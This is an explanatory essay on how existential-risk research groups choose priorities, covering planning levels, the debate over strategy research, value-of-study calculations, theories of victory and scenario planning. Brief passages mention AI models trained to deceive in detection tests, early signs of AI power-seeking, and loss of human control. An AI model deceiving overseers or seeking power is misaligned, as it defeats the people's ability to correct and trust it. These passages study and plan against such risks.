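# How existential-risk research groups set priorities and turn them into concrete objectives

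## The groups, their problem and the levels of a plan

Existential risk research is the study of dangers that could end human history or permanently ruin its prospects, and of how to reduce them. University centres, non-profits, think tanks and the research staff of large funders all do it, mostly in small teams. Each group has to choose its questions and projects, as any research organisation does. Unlike most, it works on an outcome that can happen at most once, so it gets very little evidence about whether it chose well.

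The philosopher Nick Bostrom first defined the term in *Existential Risks* (2002), which classed risks by scope, meaning how many people they affect, and by intensity, meaning whether those people can recover. An existential risk threatens all of humanity with harm from which it could not recover. The definition covers outcomes that would wipe out intelligent life from Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential", so people could live through an existential catastrophe. A brutal world government might qualify if it lasted for ever, but not if it fell after ten years, because humanity could then recover. Bostrom did not count a nuclear war between India and Pakistan as an existential risk, though it would be horrific.

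Probability here means the best estimate people can make with what they know. Before the first atomic bomb test, some people worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that it could not have, but Bostrom still counts the test as an existential risk because the people who ran it had to act on what was known at the time.

For planning, it is enough to define an existential risk roughly, as a risk of human extinction or of permanently losing most of humanity's future potential. Philosophers still argue over the exact definition. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, asks among other things whether it should refer to a loss of expected value or of potential, and what kind of probabilities it should use.

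### Who does the work

*Democratising Risk*, a book chapter about existential-risk research, lists four aims of the field: to identify the risks, map their causes, understand what an existential catastrophe would mean ethically, and devise strategies against it. Groups differ in how they divide their time among these aims and in whom they write for.

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk is a university centre in Cambridge where physicists, epidemiologists, computer scientists and political scientists study several threats side by side. According to Physics Today's *Multidisciplinary teams seek ways to mitigate existential threats* (2026), it also teaches a master's degree, and some of its researchers have worked inside government agencies to pass on their findings. Forethought is an independent non-profit that works on macrostrategy, which is research on the largest questions about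 humanity's long-term future. The careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, in its guide *Macrostrategy research*, names Forethought as the clearest current example of a group doing this research on AI.

Think tanks often write for a particular client. For example, Open Philanthropy, a large funder since renamed Coefficient Giving, commissioned Rethink Priorities' *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance*, which asked specialists how they would feel about money going to each of 53 possible aims. Coefficient Giving also has its own researchers, including a Short Timelines Special Projects team that 80,000 Hours lists among the places to do macrostrategy. A funder's researchers can influence action unusually directly because their colleagues make the grants. Coefficient Giving's AI fund has made more than 570, according to its *Navigating Transformative AI*.

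The number of people involved is tiny. 80,000 Hours guesses that only dozens do dedicated macrostrategy research relevant to AI.

### Why feedback is scarce

A company that picks a bad strategy sees its profits fall. Rozendal, Shovelain and Kristoffersson wrote a 2019 essay for Convergence Analysis, an organisation that researches existential risk strategy. In the discussion of the essay, one of them said that profit is a clear feedback mechanism that groups like theirs lack.

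Part of the trouble is that societies learned to manage epidemics, earthquakes and car accidents by trial and error. Bostrom argues that this approach cannot work for existential risks, because humanity could not recover from the first failure, and that most of the serious ones have no precedent. Meteor impacts are a partial exception, since small ones help astronomers estimate how often to expect a large one. But there is no record of past human extinctions from which to estimate the risk from an engineered pandemic or a hostile AI system. Betting odds are of little help either, because nobody who bet on extinction could collect.

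Success for these groups means that no catastrophe happens, and a group can learn little from that about whether its work helped. Suppose its members think there is a 50% chance that their work has cut the probability of a catastrophe this century from 10% to 8%, and a 50% chance that it has done nothing. The probability of a safe century is 0.92 if the work succeeded and 0.90 if it did nothing. If the century ends safely, then by Bayes' rule the members should raise their probability that they succeeded from 50% to 0.92 / (0.92 + 0.90), or about 50.5%.

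The effects a group could observe tend to arrive late and mixed with the effects of other people's work. Influence over governments may take decades to build. A paper on AI policy might contribute to a law ten years later, along with an election, a scandal and a dozen other papers. Rozendal and colleagues concede that the value of a strategy research project is hard to assess even after it has finished, because consequences are so hard to trace back to the project. As 80,000 Hours points out, researchers who work on advanced AI also cannot check their conclusions against the systems and political conditions they theorise about, because these do not exist yet.

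Worse, a group may not know whether achieving its aim would help or harm. Luke Muehlhauser called this "sign uncertainty" in Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* (2020). For example, tighter regulation of AI in the United States and Europe might reduce catastrophic risk, or it might increase that risk by favouring development in countries with lower safety standards and less interest in cooperation.

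Muehlhauser worked out what such doubt costs. Take a grant of $1 million with a 60% chance of doing nothing and a 40% chance of producing 100 units of some social benefit. Its expected value is 40 units, at $25,000 each. Now suppose that the chance of doing nothing is only 40%, and that the other 20 percentage points belong to a harm of 100 units:

(0.4 × 0) + (0.2 × −100) + (0.4 × 100) = 20 units, at $50,000 each.

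The chance of a large benefit is unchanged, and still twice the chance of a large harm, but the grant is worth half as much. When the possible benefit and harm are equal in size, the grant's expected value depends on the difference between their probabilities. If the chance of harm also rose to 40%, the expected value would be zero, however skilled the people doing the work.

Further thought does not always settle whether an action would do good or harm. In *Crucial Considerations and Wise Philanthropy*, Bostrom (2014) worked through the case for funding nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of molecules. It promises better medicine and cleaner energy, which is a reason to fund it. It could also yield new weapons of mass destruction, which is a reason not to. But someone will develop it anyway, and it is better that responsible people do, which favours funding it again. Yet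 the responsible people are already ahead, and more money would only leave less time to prepare for the dangers. He continued for several more steps, each reversing the last, and saw no reason to think he had reached the end. One explanation he offered is that nobody has practised steering the far future, whereas billions of people have tried to live a good ordinary life and found out what works.

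Until January 2025, Jesse Clifton led the Center on Long-Term Risk, which tries to prevent futures containing suffering on a vast scale ("s-risks"). In *Leadership change at the Center on Long-Term Risk* he explained that arguments had increasingly convinced him that "we are clueless about the sign" of interventions against s-risks, meaning whether they do more good than harm, and that the same might be true of attempts to improve total welfare. The other researchers on the centre's conceptual team had come to a similar view, but the rest of the staff and the board had not, and the centre continued its work. The episode shows that people with the same information and the same goal can disagree about whether their own organisation does any good, though it doesn't show that the sign is unknowable.

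### From values to outputs

The goal of reducing existential risk gives a researcher almost no guidance on what to do next. Bostrom compared the difficulty to chess. Ideally, a player would follow every line to checkmate, but there are far too many, so chess programs look some moves ahead and score the position with rough indicators, such as the number of pieces left and the safety of the king. People who want to improve the far future need similar indicators that are easier to observe than the final result and usually correlate with it.

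A plan therefore has several levels. The table shows each level in a simple example, a group worried about transformative AI (AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did).

| Level | What it fixes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Values | What matters, and how much | People born in later centuries matter as much as people alive now |
| Long-term objective | The end state to reach, or the outcome to avoid | Transformative AI arrives without an existential catastrophe |
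| Intermediate goal | A change in the world that would make the objective likelier | Less competitive pressure around the development of human-level AI |
| Project | A defined piece of work | A one-year study of how the US and Chinese governments could come to trust each other on AI |
| Output | What the group produces | A report, and briefings for officials in both countries |

Someone could accept any row of the table and reject the next. For example, a person who cares about future generations might prefer to aim for a particular kind of good society. Some groups go further and write a "theory of victory", which describes a safe end state and a plausible route to it. A person who shares the objective in the table might think that competition is harmless or that one country needs a long lead.

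The middle row needs the most care. Rethink Priorities defined an intermediate goal as more specific and directly actionable than a high-level goal, such as reducing the existential risk from AI accidents, but less so than a particular intervention. Its examples from global health and development were cheaper or better malaria vaccines and higher literacy in sub-Saharan Africa, either of which many different projects could serve. Bostrom called such indicators signposts and set two requirements for them. People must be able to tell whether a given action moves towards the signpost, and they must have strong reason to think that moving towards it is good. These requirements are in tension. "Maximise expected value" is certainly good but of no practical use, while "Maximise the number of people in this room" is easy to work towards but nobody knows whether it helps.

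The outcome comes below the last row and is what other people do differently because of the output. In the example, officials who read the report might set up a direct line for reporting AI accidents to the other government. A group's theory of change is the chain of steps by which it expects its work to reach the goal. Here, the group expects that officials will read the report and open the line, each side will misread the other less often, both will feel less need to rush, and the risk of a catastrophe will fall.

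The group gets less feedback on the later steps in the chain. It can count its briefings and ask the officials whether the report influenced them. It may find some measure of competitive pressure, but it cannot observe how much the risk of catastrophe fell.

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy who now works at the AI company Anthropic, thinks that feedback in AI safety has improved a great deal. In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, a 2025 interview, he listed 39 projects he wanted to see, many with measurable results. For instance, researchers can train an AI model to deceive and then test whether a given method catches it. Such a test helps the people running the project, but it is less useful to a group deciding between that project and a quite different one, because it doesn't show whether the method would work on a more capable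 system, whether companies would use it, or how much safer the world would be if they did.

### Convergence's classification of research

Each level of a plan raises its own questions, and Rozendal and colleagues sorted research by the level it serves. They were arguing for more effort on strategy, but their classification is useful even if one rejects that argument.

*Values research* is about what to value, and is roughly the same as ethics. It yields a high-level goal, such as minimising existential risk. Convergence defines *strategy research* as "high-level research on how to best achieve a high-level goal". One strategy question is how to divide money and people between AI, pandemics and nuclear war, given the size and timing of each risk. *Tactics research* is about how to carry out one part of the resulting plan. Convergence's example starts from the intermediate goal in the table,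 reducing the competitive dynamics around human-level AI, and the tactics question is how to foster trust and cooperation between the US and Chinese governments on AI development. *Implementation* follows tactics research and is a broad category that includes persuading decision-makers, training new researchers and sometimes commissioning more research.

An answer near the top applies to more decisions but gives less guidance on each one. "Low-level" here means close to action, not lower in quality or importance.

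Two other types of research support all of these. *Informing research* finds out what the world is like. A strategist who has worked out how resources should depend on the size of each risk still needs someone to estimate the sizes. *Improvement research* makes other research better by refining its methods or borrowing models from other fields, such as a study of how far moral philosophers should trust their intuitions. The paper also argues that facts are worth more to people who have a strategy. A group with a view of how biological risk arises can ask which dangers a better method for writing genes increases and how to respond, while news of the method means little to a group without such a view.

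A group that skips strategy still acts on an unspoken one, which it may never have examined. One example is "when something seems important, try to persuade influential people of that", which can do harm if the group chooses the people or the message badly.

The boundary between strategy and tactics is gradual, and a study of how to write prudent national AI policies could be both tactics research and informing research. The terms "macrostrategy", "global priorities research" and "AI strategy" also overlap with what Convergence calls strategy research, and 80,000 Hours notes that the field has no single agreed term.

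The scheme also makes the process look more orderly than it is. The essay describes the levels as a spine, with each one supplying what the next needs. When a reader objected, Kristoffersson agreed that the picture leaves out important dynamics and said that useful strategy research cannot be done entirely without tactics and data. Rozendal added that the work is "very iterative" and that the essay presents it as one-way for clarity. Work at the lower levels can also change decisions at the higher ones. Outsiders have trouble judging how receptive policymakers are to existential risk, so a group may have to talk to some before it can say whether a strategy that relies on them makes sense. And if the study of US–Chinese trust found that neither government would accept any form of inspection, the group would have reason to reconsider its intermediate goal as well as its next project.

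## How much strategy research to do before acting

A group with a goal and a budget must decide how much of the budget to spend on choosing a plan. In a 2019 essay, Rozendal and colleagues argued that people working on existential risk were spending too little on this. They wrote it for Convergence Analysis, which had an interest in the answer because the essay was partly meant to explain why the field needed an organisation like it.

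### Why strategy might come first

The argument starts from strategic uncertainty, which means not knowing which actions help, which do little and which do harm. Rozendal and colleagues thought that the field had only a basic understanding of each thing it would need to know for strategic clarity: who the relevant actors are, what actions are open to them, how the future might develop from those actions, which sequences of actions make good plans, how to rank those plans, and whether it has missed anything important. Bostrom had already written of AI risk that "for many key parameters, we are radically uncertain even about their sign", and Luke Muehlhauser later reported little consensus on which intermediate goals would help.

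Ignorance is a reason to do research only if the answers would change people's plans and researchers can find them with reasonable effort. The earlier realisations that AI and synthetic biology might be existential risks redirected much of the field's work. The authors named open questions whose answers could do the same, such as how the total risk divides among its possible causes and how likely civilisation would be to recover from a collapse. They said less about the effort required. They believed that some attempts to answer such questions would succeed, but admitted that it is hard to predict which.

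A group could instead learn by acting, and some facts are hard to learn any other way. But acting is risky for people who don't yet know what helps. For instance, a clumsy approach to officials could make governments take existential risk less seriously. The paper argued that strategy research is less likely to do direct harm, because its recommendations are general and other people have time to catch a mistake before anyone carries them out.

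In reply to the essay, Max Daniel, who was in the first cohort of a research training programme at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and later joined Coefficient Giving, pointed out that much contact with the world is safe. A researcher can interview government staff, study past cases or take a job in government without recommending anything. Rozendal agreed, and said the warning should have been about trying to change the world rather than interacting with it. This narrows the argument a good deal, because a group can collect evidence from officials while still working out its strategy.

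### The S-curve

Rozendal and colleagues also proposed a model of how the value of research changes as a field matures. For each level of research (values, strategy and tactics), they expect a graph of total value against progress in the field to be S-shaped, nearly flat at first, then steep, then flat again. For someone choosing where to put the next researcher, the slope matters most because it shows how much value a little more work would add.

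The line starts flat for two reasons. First, people may still be unclear about values, the level above strategy. A strategist who hasn't settled what to value will often study questions that turn out not to matter, though more work on values can fix that. Second, the problems are vague and tangled, and someone has to clarify the concepts and pick out the central questions. Moral philosophy doesn't help with this, so strategists have to do it themselves, and it is slow work.

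The line steepens once answers from the level above have ruled out many irrelevant questions. A larger share of projects then succeed, and each success suggests several new questions. The paper predicts exponential growth in this phase.

Eventually researchers answer the big questions or find them intractable. The remaining questions are conceptually hard, depend on information that nobody has yet, or belong to the level below. By then, work at that level has got past its own slow start, and an extra researcher adds more value there.

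The paper concludes from this that, as a rule of thumb, a group should "do research at the highest level that is most sensitive to new information". The group would start with values and move down until it reached a level where more research could still change its plans substantially. The paper recommends strategy research because the goal of reducing existential risk seemed unlikely to change much with further reflection, while the strategy for achieving it seemed largely undecided.

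The rule applies to the next unit of effort, not the whole budget. Moral philosophers, for example, may do more good by staying in moral philosophy, where they are already skilled, than by retraining. The paper also recommends putting some money into tactics research and a little into implementation. Researchers might find tactics that work under many strategies or learn something that settles a strategic question, and a group with trained people can respond faster when the strategy becomes clear.

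The model is a conjecture, with no supporting data and no units on either axis. It is also hard to tell where a field is on the curve, because progress is slow at both ends. A field that has made little progress in five years should continue strategy research if it is still clarifying its concepts, but move on to tactics if it has run out of questions it can answer.

### What strategists do

*Four components of strategy research* (Aird, Shovelain and colleagues, 2020) divides this work into four components, which a group would usually take in order but can also move between.

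*Mapping the space* means listing the possible actions and their possible consequences. A group might begin with what other people already do about the problem and what has worked on similar ones. It can then look for intermediate options, such as hybrids, as well as more extreme versions and completely different approaches. The list should include ways to fail. For example, if a group plans to talk to national security officials, overly dramatic warnings could make the officials ignore later ones.

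*Constructing strategies* means combining actions and ordering them. One example combines funding PhDs in biosecurity, recruiting senior researchers to the subject, and introducing experts to policymakers. These actions could achieve more together than separately, and their order matters. For instance, introductions may be of little use before there are enough experts to introduce.

*Modelling causality* means working out what each combination would lead to, in words or numbers. For example, the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters made a quantitative model of a package of measures on alternative foods.

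*Prioritising* means comparing the strategies by expected value, whether or not anyone calculates it explicitly. The authors expect the best strategies to be far better than typical ones. They also distinguish which risk should get the most money in the long run from which should get money first.

In the discussion of the essay, one of its contributors suspected that modelling was the hardest component, but that mapping was harder than it looks. A group can easily map part of the space and overestimate how much it has covered. The contributor also thought that some of the biggest successes had come from mapping, such as noticing that a nuclear war could cause a global famine. If so, a group that goes straight to ranking the options it already knows may skip the most valuable part of the work.

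### How strategy research can do harm

Rozendal and colleagues conceded that strategy research can also do harm. Some findings may be information hazards, which are true information that creates a risk when people find or spread it. A researcher who maps possible catastrophes may discover a new one, and publishing it could inspire someone malicious or careless. Publishing a plan also lets people with conflicting aims obstruct it. Rozendal and colleagues advised against identifying such conflicts publicly unless the other side definitely already knows about the group and its plans.

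Bad research can also confuse people, and it makes good research harder to find. Strategists who exaggerate how little anyone knows may persuade careful people to hold back while careless people take the lead. Much of the work may also waste money and talent that could have done more good elsewhere. The paper calls it "very likely" that this was true of a number of projects.

They still considered strategy research safer than action because its recommendations are general. A case in 80,000 Hours' 2026 review of macrostrategy suggests that general ideas can also do great harm if nobody uses the available time to catch mistakes. In 1968 the biologist Paul Ehrlich's book *The Population Bomb* predicted imminent worldwide famine, and several governments acted on fears of overpopulation that were wildly overblown. Many Indian states made people undergo sterilisation to obtain water, electricity,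 ration cards or medical care, and China introduced its one-child policy.

### The objection that the good questions are exhausted

Daniel agreed that there was a lot of strategic uncertainty but doubted that more strategy research would reduce it. He thought there was very little room for useful strategy research that did not draw on data or tactics, and that the existential-risk field had already done most of it. He stressed that he held this view weakly and had no clear arguments or data for it.

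His main evidence was how few specific results he could name from the previous five years. The Future of Humanity Institute and others had put considerable resources into strategy research, and he would have expected to be able to name more if further research were still very valuable. He accepted that the research had produced valuable insights, for example that humans pose a much larger existential risk to themselves than nature does. But he thought that most of the remaining questions were either intractable or required close knowledge of a particular setting, such as information from inside an organisation. He was enthusiastic about work that would immediately help Open Philanthropy allocate its money, but pessimistic about outsiders considering in the abstract how to divide resources between risks.

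Daniel preferred to look for informative research projects that would be easy to do. He suggested collecting better data on how much money goes into AI research, listing AI milestones that forecasters could use, and interviewing US officials about how they understand AI. He thought he could come up with 10 to 100 such projects whose answers he would pay significant sums for.

Kristoffersson accepted in reply that strategists need some data and tactics, but less than Daniel believed. He said that broadly similar research had produced the idea of existential risk reduction, and that Convergence hoped to do more of it in a somewhat different way. Daniel replied that many important considerations probably remained undiscovered, but he doubted that anyone could reliably find them through this kind of research. He noted that they were making different predictions, and that Convergence could prove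 him wrong by producing valuable strategy research within the next few years. Kristoffersson hoped to do so, but warned that foundational research may take time.

Daniel's description fits the late phase of the S-curve. Both sides could accept the model and disagree only about where the field was on the curve.

### What researchers have found since

Neither side said what would count as valuable or who would judge. Daniel soon made his own check by asking readers, in *What are novel major insights from longtermist macrostrategy or global priorities research* (2020), for ideas that were new since 2015 and as important as longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. Tobias Baumann answered that there had been none, though he thought researchers had made significant progress through smaller insights and by refining and spreading older ideas. Three months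 later Daniel agreed that no single insight had met his standard. But most of the period he asked about came before his exchange with Convergence, so the answers help explain his scepticism more than they test his prediction.

People drew different lessons from the shortage. Stefan Schubert suggested that early researchers had been so good that they found most of the major insights quickly. If he is right, funders should expect fewer major insights from now on. Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy thought "major insights" were the wrong thing to look for. She pointed to better analysis of when transformative AI might arrive, how quickly it might improve and what risks it might bring. None of this work was definitive, but she found all of it useful for deciding where Open Philanthropy's money should go. Owen Cotton-Barratt added that people may take several years to recognise an idea as major,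 so a check after a few years could miss some.

Daniel came to favour more gradual progress. He would rather have ten thorough studies of narrow questions than ten shallow attempts at a large one, even if eight of the narrow studies proved useless. His example was Leopold Aschenbrenner's paper on existential risk and economic growth, which models one part of the question of whether faster growth is good. He thought 10 to 100 papers like it would put him in a great position to revise his answer.

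More recent evidence is mixed. For *Are longtermist ideas getting harder to find?*, a writer who posts as OscarD (2025) read at least part of every essay in the academic collection *Essays on Longtermism*, looking for new ideas that should change what large organisations do. He found surprisingly few, and called the collection weak evidence that ideas were running out. He pointed out that such books mostly exist to make a subject academically respectable, and that the interesting ideas tend to appear earlier in blog posts and working papers. He also listed ideas that would have met his standard. Most were old, but the list included work on how to make the future better beyond avoiding catastrophe, the subject of a recent series by Forethought.

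The best evidence against Daniel's view is in Zershaaneh Qureshi's April 2026 review for 80,000 Hours. Qureshi reports that people now work on AI risks well beyond misalignment, the risk that AI systems pursue goals their developers did not intend. Some try to stop anyone from using AI to engineer a pandemic, and others measure how far AI is disempowering people. Qureshi says that macrostrategy research partly motivated this expansion and considers such research valuable under many different assumptions about which risks are real.

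It is hard to tell how much credit the research deserves. The change had begun by 2020, when Daniel and Baumann both noted that concerns about AI had become more diverse, and Daniel was unsure how far macrostrategy research had caused it. Events probably contributed too, since AI systems that know a lot of biology give people more reason to worry about AI and pandemics. The review also recommends macrostrategy as a career, so its author was looking for successes. Several of the successes it cites began before 2019. For example, Qureshi traces the idea of AI welfare, which is now on Anthropic's agenda, to early work by Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom. Such cases show that strategy research can be influential after a long delay, but they are weak evidence of whether the next project will be.

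Convergence's record doesn't settle the matter either. The organisation reported in its *Convergence 2024 Impact Review* that its nine-person team had published 20 articles that year. It also said that its advice had directly informed a rule proposed by the US Bureau of Industry and Security on reporting requirements for AI, and that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI had incorporated some of its recommendations. These would be real achievements, but in Convergence's own classification, advice on the contents of a particular rule is much closer to tactics than to strategy.

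Daniel seems right that discoveries on the scale of the early ones have become rare. But if "valuable strategy research" includes identifying neglected risks and persuading people to work on them, the research has probably continued to be useful, though nobody has shown how much of the change would have happened without it.

### When a study is worth its cost

A simple calculation shows what a group has to believe for more research to be worthwhile. The numbers are invented. Suppose a group can spend its budget on goal A or goal B. Goal A is equally likely to produce 10 units of benefit or 5 units of harm, and the group doesn't know which. Goal B produces 2 units for certain. If the group acts at once, A is worth

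(0.5 × 10) + (0.5 × −5) = 2.5 units,

which is more than 2, so the group should choose A.

Now suppose it can first commission a study of whether A is good or bad. The study costs a fifth of the budget and gives the right answer with probability *q*, whichever answer is true. The group will pursue A if the study finds that A is good, and B otherwise. Ignoring the cost for now, there are four possible results:

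| Truth about A | Study's answer | Probability | Choice | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Right | 0.5*q* | A | 10 |
| Good | Wrong | 0.5(1 − *q*) | B | 2 |
| Bad | Right | 0.5*q* | B | 2 |
| Bad | Wrong | 0.5(1 − *q*) | A | −5 |

Multiplying each result by its probability and adding them up gives

5*q* + (1 − *q*) + *q* − 2.5(1 − *q*) = 7.5*q* − 1.5.

The group has only four-fifths of its budget left. If results shrink in proportion to spending, the plan is worth

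0.8 × (7.5*q* − 1.5) = 6*q* − 1.2.

The study is worth doing if the plan's value with it, 6*q* − 1.2, is more than the 2.5 units from acting at once, which requires *q* to be above about 0.62. The plan is worth 4.8 units with a perfect study, 3.6 with one that is right 80% of the time, and only 2.4 with one that is right 60% of the time. The group should still follow such a study if someone else has already done it, since the plan is then worth 7.5*q* − 1.5, or 3 units, but it shouldn't do one itself.

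The study is valuable only because it can change the group's choice. If the worse outcome of A were a benefit of 3 units instead of a harm of 5, A would beat B either way, and even a perfect study would waste a fifth of the budget. Rozendal and colleagues made a similar point about the whole field. If people already know enough to act but few are willing or able to, money would do more good persuading influential people or helping people with good judgement gain influence.

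In terms of the example, Convergence emphasised the 5 units of harm that a group risks by acting too early, whereas Daniel doubted that desk research on very large questions is accurate enough, which amounts to a low *q*. A group can rarely check whether its past strategy research was right, so it has to guess *q*, and whether it guesses 0.6 or 0.7 determines whether the study is worth doing.

### When to act without further study

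Research also takes time, and an opportunity may disappear before the research is finished. Suppose the study in the example is right 80% of the time, but has a probability *p* of finishing too late for the group to achieve anything. The plan is then worth 3.6 × (1 − *p*), which falls below 2.5 once *p* exceeds about 31%. Above that, the group should pursue A immediately, even though A is as likely to do harm as good.

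Rozendal and colleagues accepted that the more likely a dangerous event, such as the invention of human-level AI, is to come soon, the stronger the case for acting on one's current best guess. In 2019 they were reluctant to do so, because they were very unsure when such AI would arrive and thought that hurried measures, such as raising the alarm without nuance, often do damage in the long run. They also argued that many promising strategies need years to work and may have a high expected value even allowing for the chance that time runs out.

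That reluctance is harder to defend now. Qureshi writes that some of the risks researchers identified seem to have started materialising, as there are early signs that AI systems might seek power and people have used AI for sophisticated cyberattacks. She still wants some people to look further ahead, even though better AI tools may make such questions easier to answer later, because nobody knows which risks will prove most urgent.

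A group may also have to act because someone else is about to do something hard to reverse. Rozendal and colleagues gave the example of a government that adopts a national AI policy prematurely and so closes off better strategies. They would first try to persuade the government to wait. If that fails, a group may do better to step in and limit the damage, even if it would have been best for everyone to wait. They thought some such decisions were already under way, but that only some groups could influence them.

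A group can take steps that go beyond further study but fall short of a large, irreversible commitment. Coalitions can take decades to build, so a group that expects to need one has a reason to start before its strategy is complete. One suggestion for AI policy is to concentrate on near- and medium-term measures, where a group would learn somewhat less but be much less likely to do lasting harm.

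## Choosing the long-term objective

A group can state its long-term objective as a list of outcomes to avoid or as an end state to reach. People who work on AI governance have often listed outcomes to avoid, such as humans losing control of AI systems or someone using AI to commit a catastrophic attack, and then looked for ways to prevent each one. In 2024, Convergence Analysis argued that the field should instead describe a safe end state and work out how to reach it.

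### Existential security

The end state it proposed is *existential security*, in which AI poses almost no existential risk, either permanently or at least until humanity has had time to plan its future carefully. This is a demanding standard because small risks add up. As Convergence Analysis pointed out, a 1% chance of catastrophe each year comes to about 63% over a century (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). Even a 0.1% annual risk comes to nearly 10% per century. Convergence therefore preferred an end state in which the risk keeps falling. If it starts at 1% and shrinks by a twentieth every year, the chance of a catastrophe over all future time is only about 18%.

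A lasting reduction in risk can also be worth much more than a temporary one. If humanity faces a 10% chance of catastrophe in every century, it will survive nine more centuries on average. Removing this century's risk would raise the average to 10, whereas halving the risk in every century would raise it to 19. *High Risk, Low Reward*, a summary of a paper by the philosopher David Thorstad, argues that if each century is better than the last, high risk in later centuries makes surviving this one less valuable, because humanity will probably not reach the best centuries anyway.

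Under this standard, Convergence did not count mutually assured destruction as safety, in which nuclear powers deter each other by threatening to retaliate, because it works only while their leaders behave rationally. One reader suggested a similar stand-off between a few powers with advanced AI. Another replied that each side would keep racing to build more capable systems, so the stand-off would last only a few years.

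### Theories of victory

Convergence borrowed the term "theory of victory" from warfare. A theory of victory combines an end state, which Convergence calls an endgame, with a strategy for reaching it. Convergence expected that having one would make planning easier, and compared it to learning chess. A beginner can memorise opening traps one by one, or learn an opening such as the London System, a single arrangement of pieces that works against most replies. The comparison is a little generous, since the London System has proved sound over many thousands of games and theories of victory have no similar record.

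A shared end state could also stop groups from undermining each other. For instance, publishing the full details of AI models might prevent one company from becoming too powerful, but it might also help terrorists. A group that considers only one of these dangers could easily make the other worse.

Convergence wanted a theory of victory to be plausible, action-guiding and sustainable. For example, a plan to persuade every major AI company to stop work immediately and voluntarily is not very plausible. Hoping that an unforeseen technical barrier will halt AI progress might turn out well, but it doesn't tell anyone what to do. A sustainable theory keeps the risk falling. Convergence later added that the end state should leave humanity's options open, because a world could be safe from extinction and still be a permanent dictatorship.

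It discussed three candidates. The first is a *moratorium*, an international agreement that indefinitely prevents anyone from developing AI beyond some threshold. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky has called for a worldwide limit on the computing power used to train AI, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. Under his proposal, the limit would fall as training methods became more efficient, and states would have to be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. The physicist Anthony Aguirre argues that people could still get nearly all the benefits they want from less powerful systems. A moratorium also leaves options open, since humanity could lift it after learning how to build stronger systems safely.

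The difficulty is getting every capable country to join and comply. Efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons have been largely successful since the Cold War, which is some reason for optimism. But nuclear weapons have only a destructive use, whereas AI could bring better medicine and faster economic growth, so governments would give up more. People can also copy an AI model once someone has trained it.

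The second candidate is an *AI leviathan*, a well-controlled AI system (or an agency equipped with one) powerful enough to stop anyone else from building dangerous AI. The first developer of transformative AI could set it up alone, or several governments could do so together. A leviathan could enforce a moratorium that ordinary institutions could not, but a mistake in its design might be impossible to correct. Convergence admitted that the theory does not explain who should build the system or how to make it represent humanity's interests.

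Convergence suggested that a leviathan isn't worth building if the first transformative system is more likely to have bad goals than a moratorium is to succeed without a leviathan. This test can give the wrong answer. Suppose the system has a 30% chance of having bad goals, a moratorium has a 20% chance of succeeding, and either failure would be catastrophic. By this test, the leviathan isn't worth building, although it would succeed 70% of the time and the moratorium only 20%. On these assumptions, the group should compare the chance of bad goals with the chance that the moratorium *fails*.

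The third candidate is *defensive acceleration*, a term introduced by Vitalik Buterin, the founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. It aims for AI to improve protective technologies, such as those for cybersecurity and biosecurity, faster than it improves means of attack. Governments could pay for defensive research and prohibit some offensive technologies. However, companies seeking profit will not reliably choose defensive projects, and it is often hard to predict whether a technology will favour attack or defence. Convergence thought this approach might work better alongside a moratorium than alone.

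Convergence favoured actions that help with several of the three theories, such as making the public more aware of AI risk, over choosing one theory before it is clearly better. If there are few such actions, a group might do better to commit to one theory or a few compatible ones. Other organisations have since set out their own theories, including the nine strategic visions of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) and the international "Halt" favoured by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

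### Testing a theory against several futures

Whether a theory of victory works may depend on facts that nobody knows yet, such as when transformative AI will arrive. Convergence advised against planning around a single forecast because predictions about AI had a poor record. In a large survey, Katja Grace and colleagues found that AI experts disagreed widely and that their answers changed with the wording of the questions. An analysis of a 2019 tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus found that its AI predictions only narrowly beat chance, though analysts who looked at a different set of AI questions thought the site had done better. The Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts and skilled forecasters to debate existential risks for months, but their estimates of the risk from AI did not converge.

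Convergence proposed *scenario planning* as a complement to forecasting. Planners choose a few important uncertainties, give each a small number of possible values, and combine these into scenarios. They then ask how each plan would do in every scenario.

As a simplified example, a group might be unsure whether transformative AI will arrive in 5 years or 20, and whether it will be easy or hard to align with its developers' goals. The group could help companies adopt the best existing safety methods, which would be enough only if alignment is easy. Or it could work for a moratorium, which would take ten years to negotiate.

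| Scenario | Safety methods | Moratorium |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years, easy alignment | Succeed | Too late |
| 5 years, hard alignment | Fail | Too late |
| 20 years, easy alignment | Succeed | Succeeds |
| 20 years, hard alignment | Fail | Succeeds |

The plans do equally well in the two middle rows, so to choose a plan, the group only has to judge whether the first row is more likely than the last. If it gives the first row a probability of 30% and the last 20%, it should work on safety methods. It should also look for a new plan for the second row, where both current plans fail. The group still needs a forecast, but it now knows which forecast would change its decision. Convergence gave this as one of the main benefits of the method.

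Planners have to consider the uncertainties together because they can interact. For example, a group might generally want transformative AI to arrive later, but if alignment is easy, an earlier arrival might be better because people would get the benefits sooner.

The number of combinations grows quickly, and Convergence estimated that about four to six uncertainties is the most that people can practically work through by hand. Hua and Belfield studied how well EU competition law would hold up under different kinds of AI development, and their variables gave 486 combinations. They assessed each variable separately instead, so they could miss interactions. Kilian and colleagues listed 14 uncertainties, which gave more than 15 million combinations. They surveyed experts and used a computer to reduce the answers to four representative scenarios. This made the problem manageable, but the scenarios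 depend on expert forecasts, and the reason for using scenarios was that forecasts are unreliable.

Considering even one uncertainty can help a group choose its objective. Anthropic has planned for optimistic, intermediate and pessimistic cases about how hard AI safety will be. It wants better ways to make AI systems safe and to measure how safe they are. Measurement is useful in all three cases. If safety is easy, measurements can confirm that a system is safe, and if safety is impossible, they can provide evidence to convince others that it is.

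If no single plan does well in every scenario, a group can prepare a conditional one, such as working on technical safety for now but switching to a moratorium if tests show that alignment is hard.

### Survival, a near-best future or less suffering

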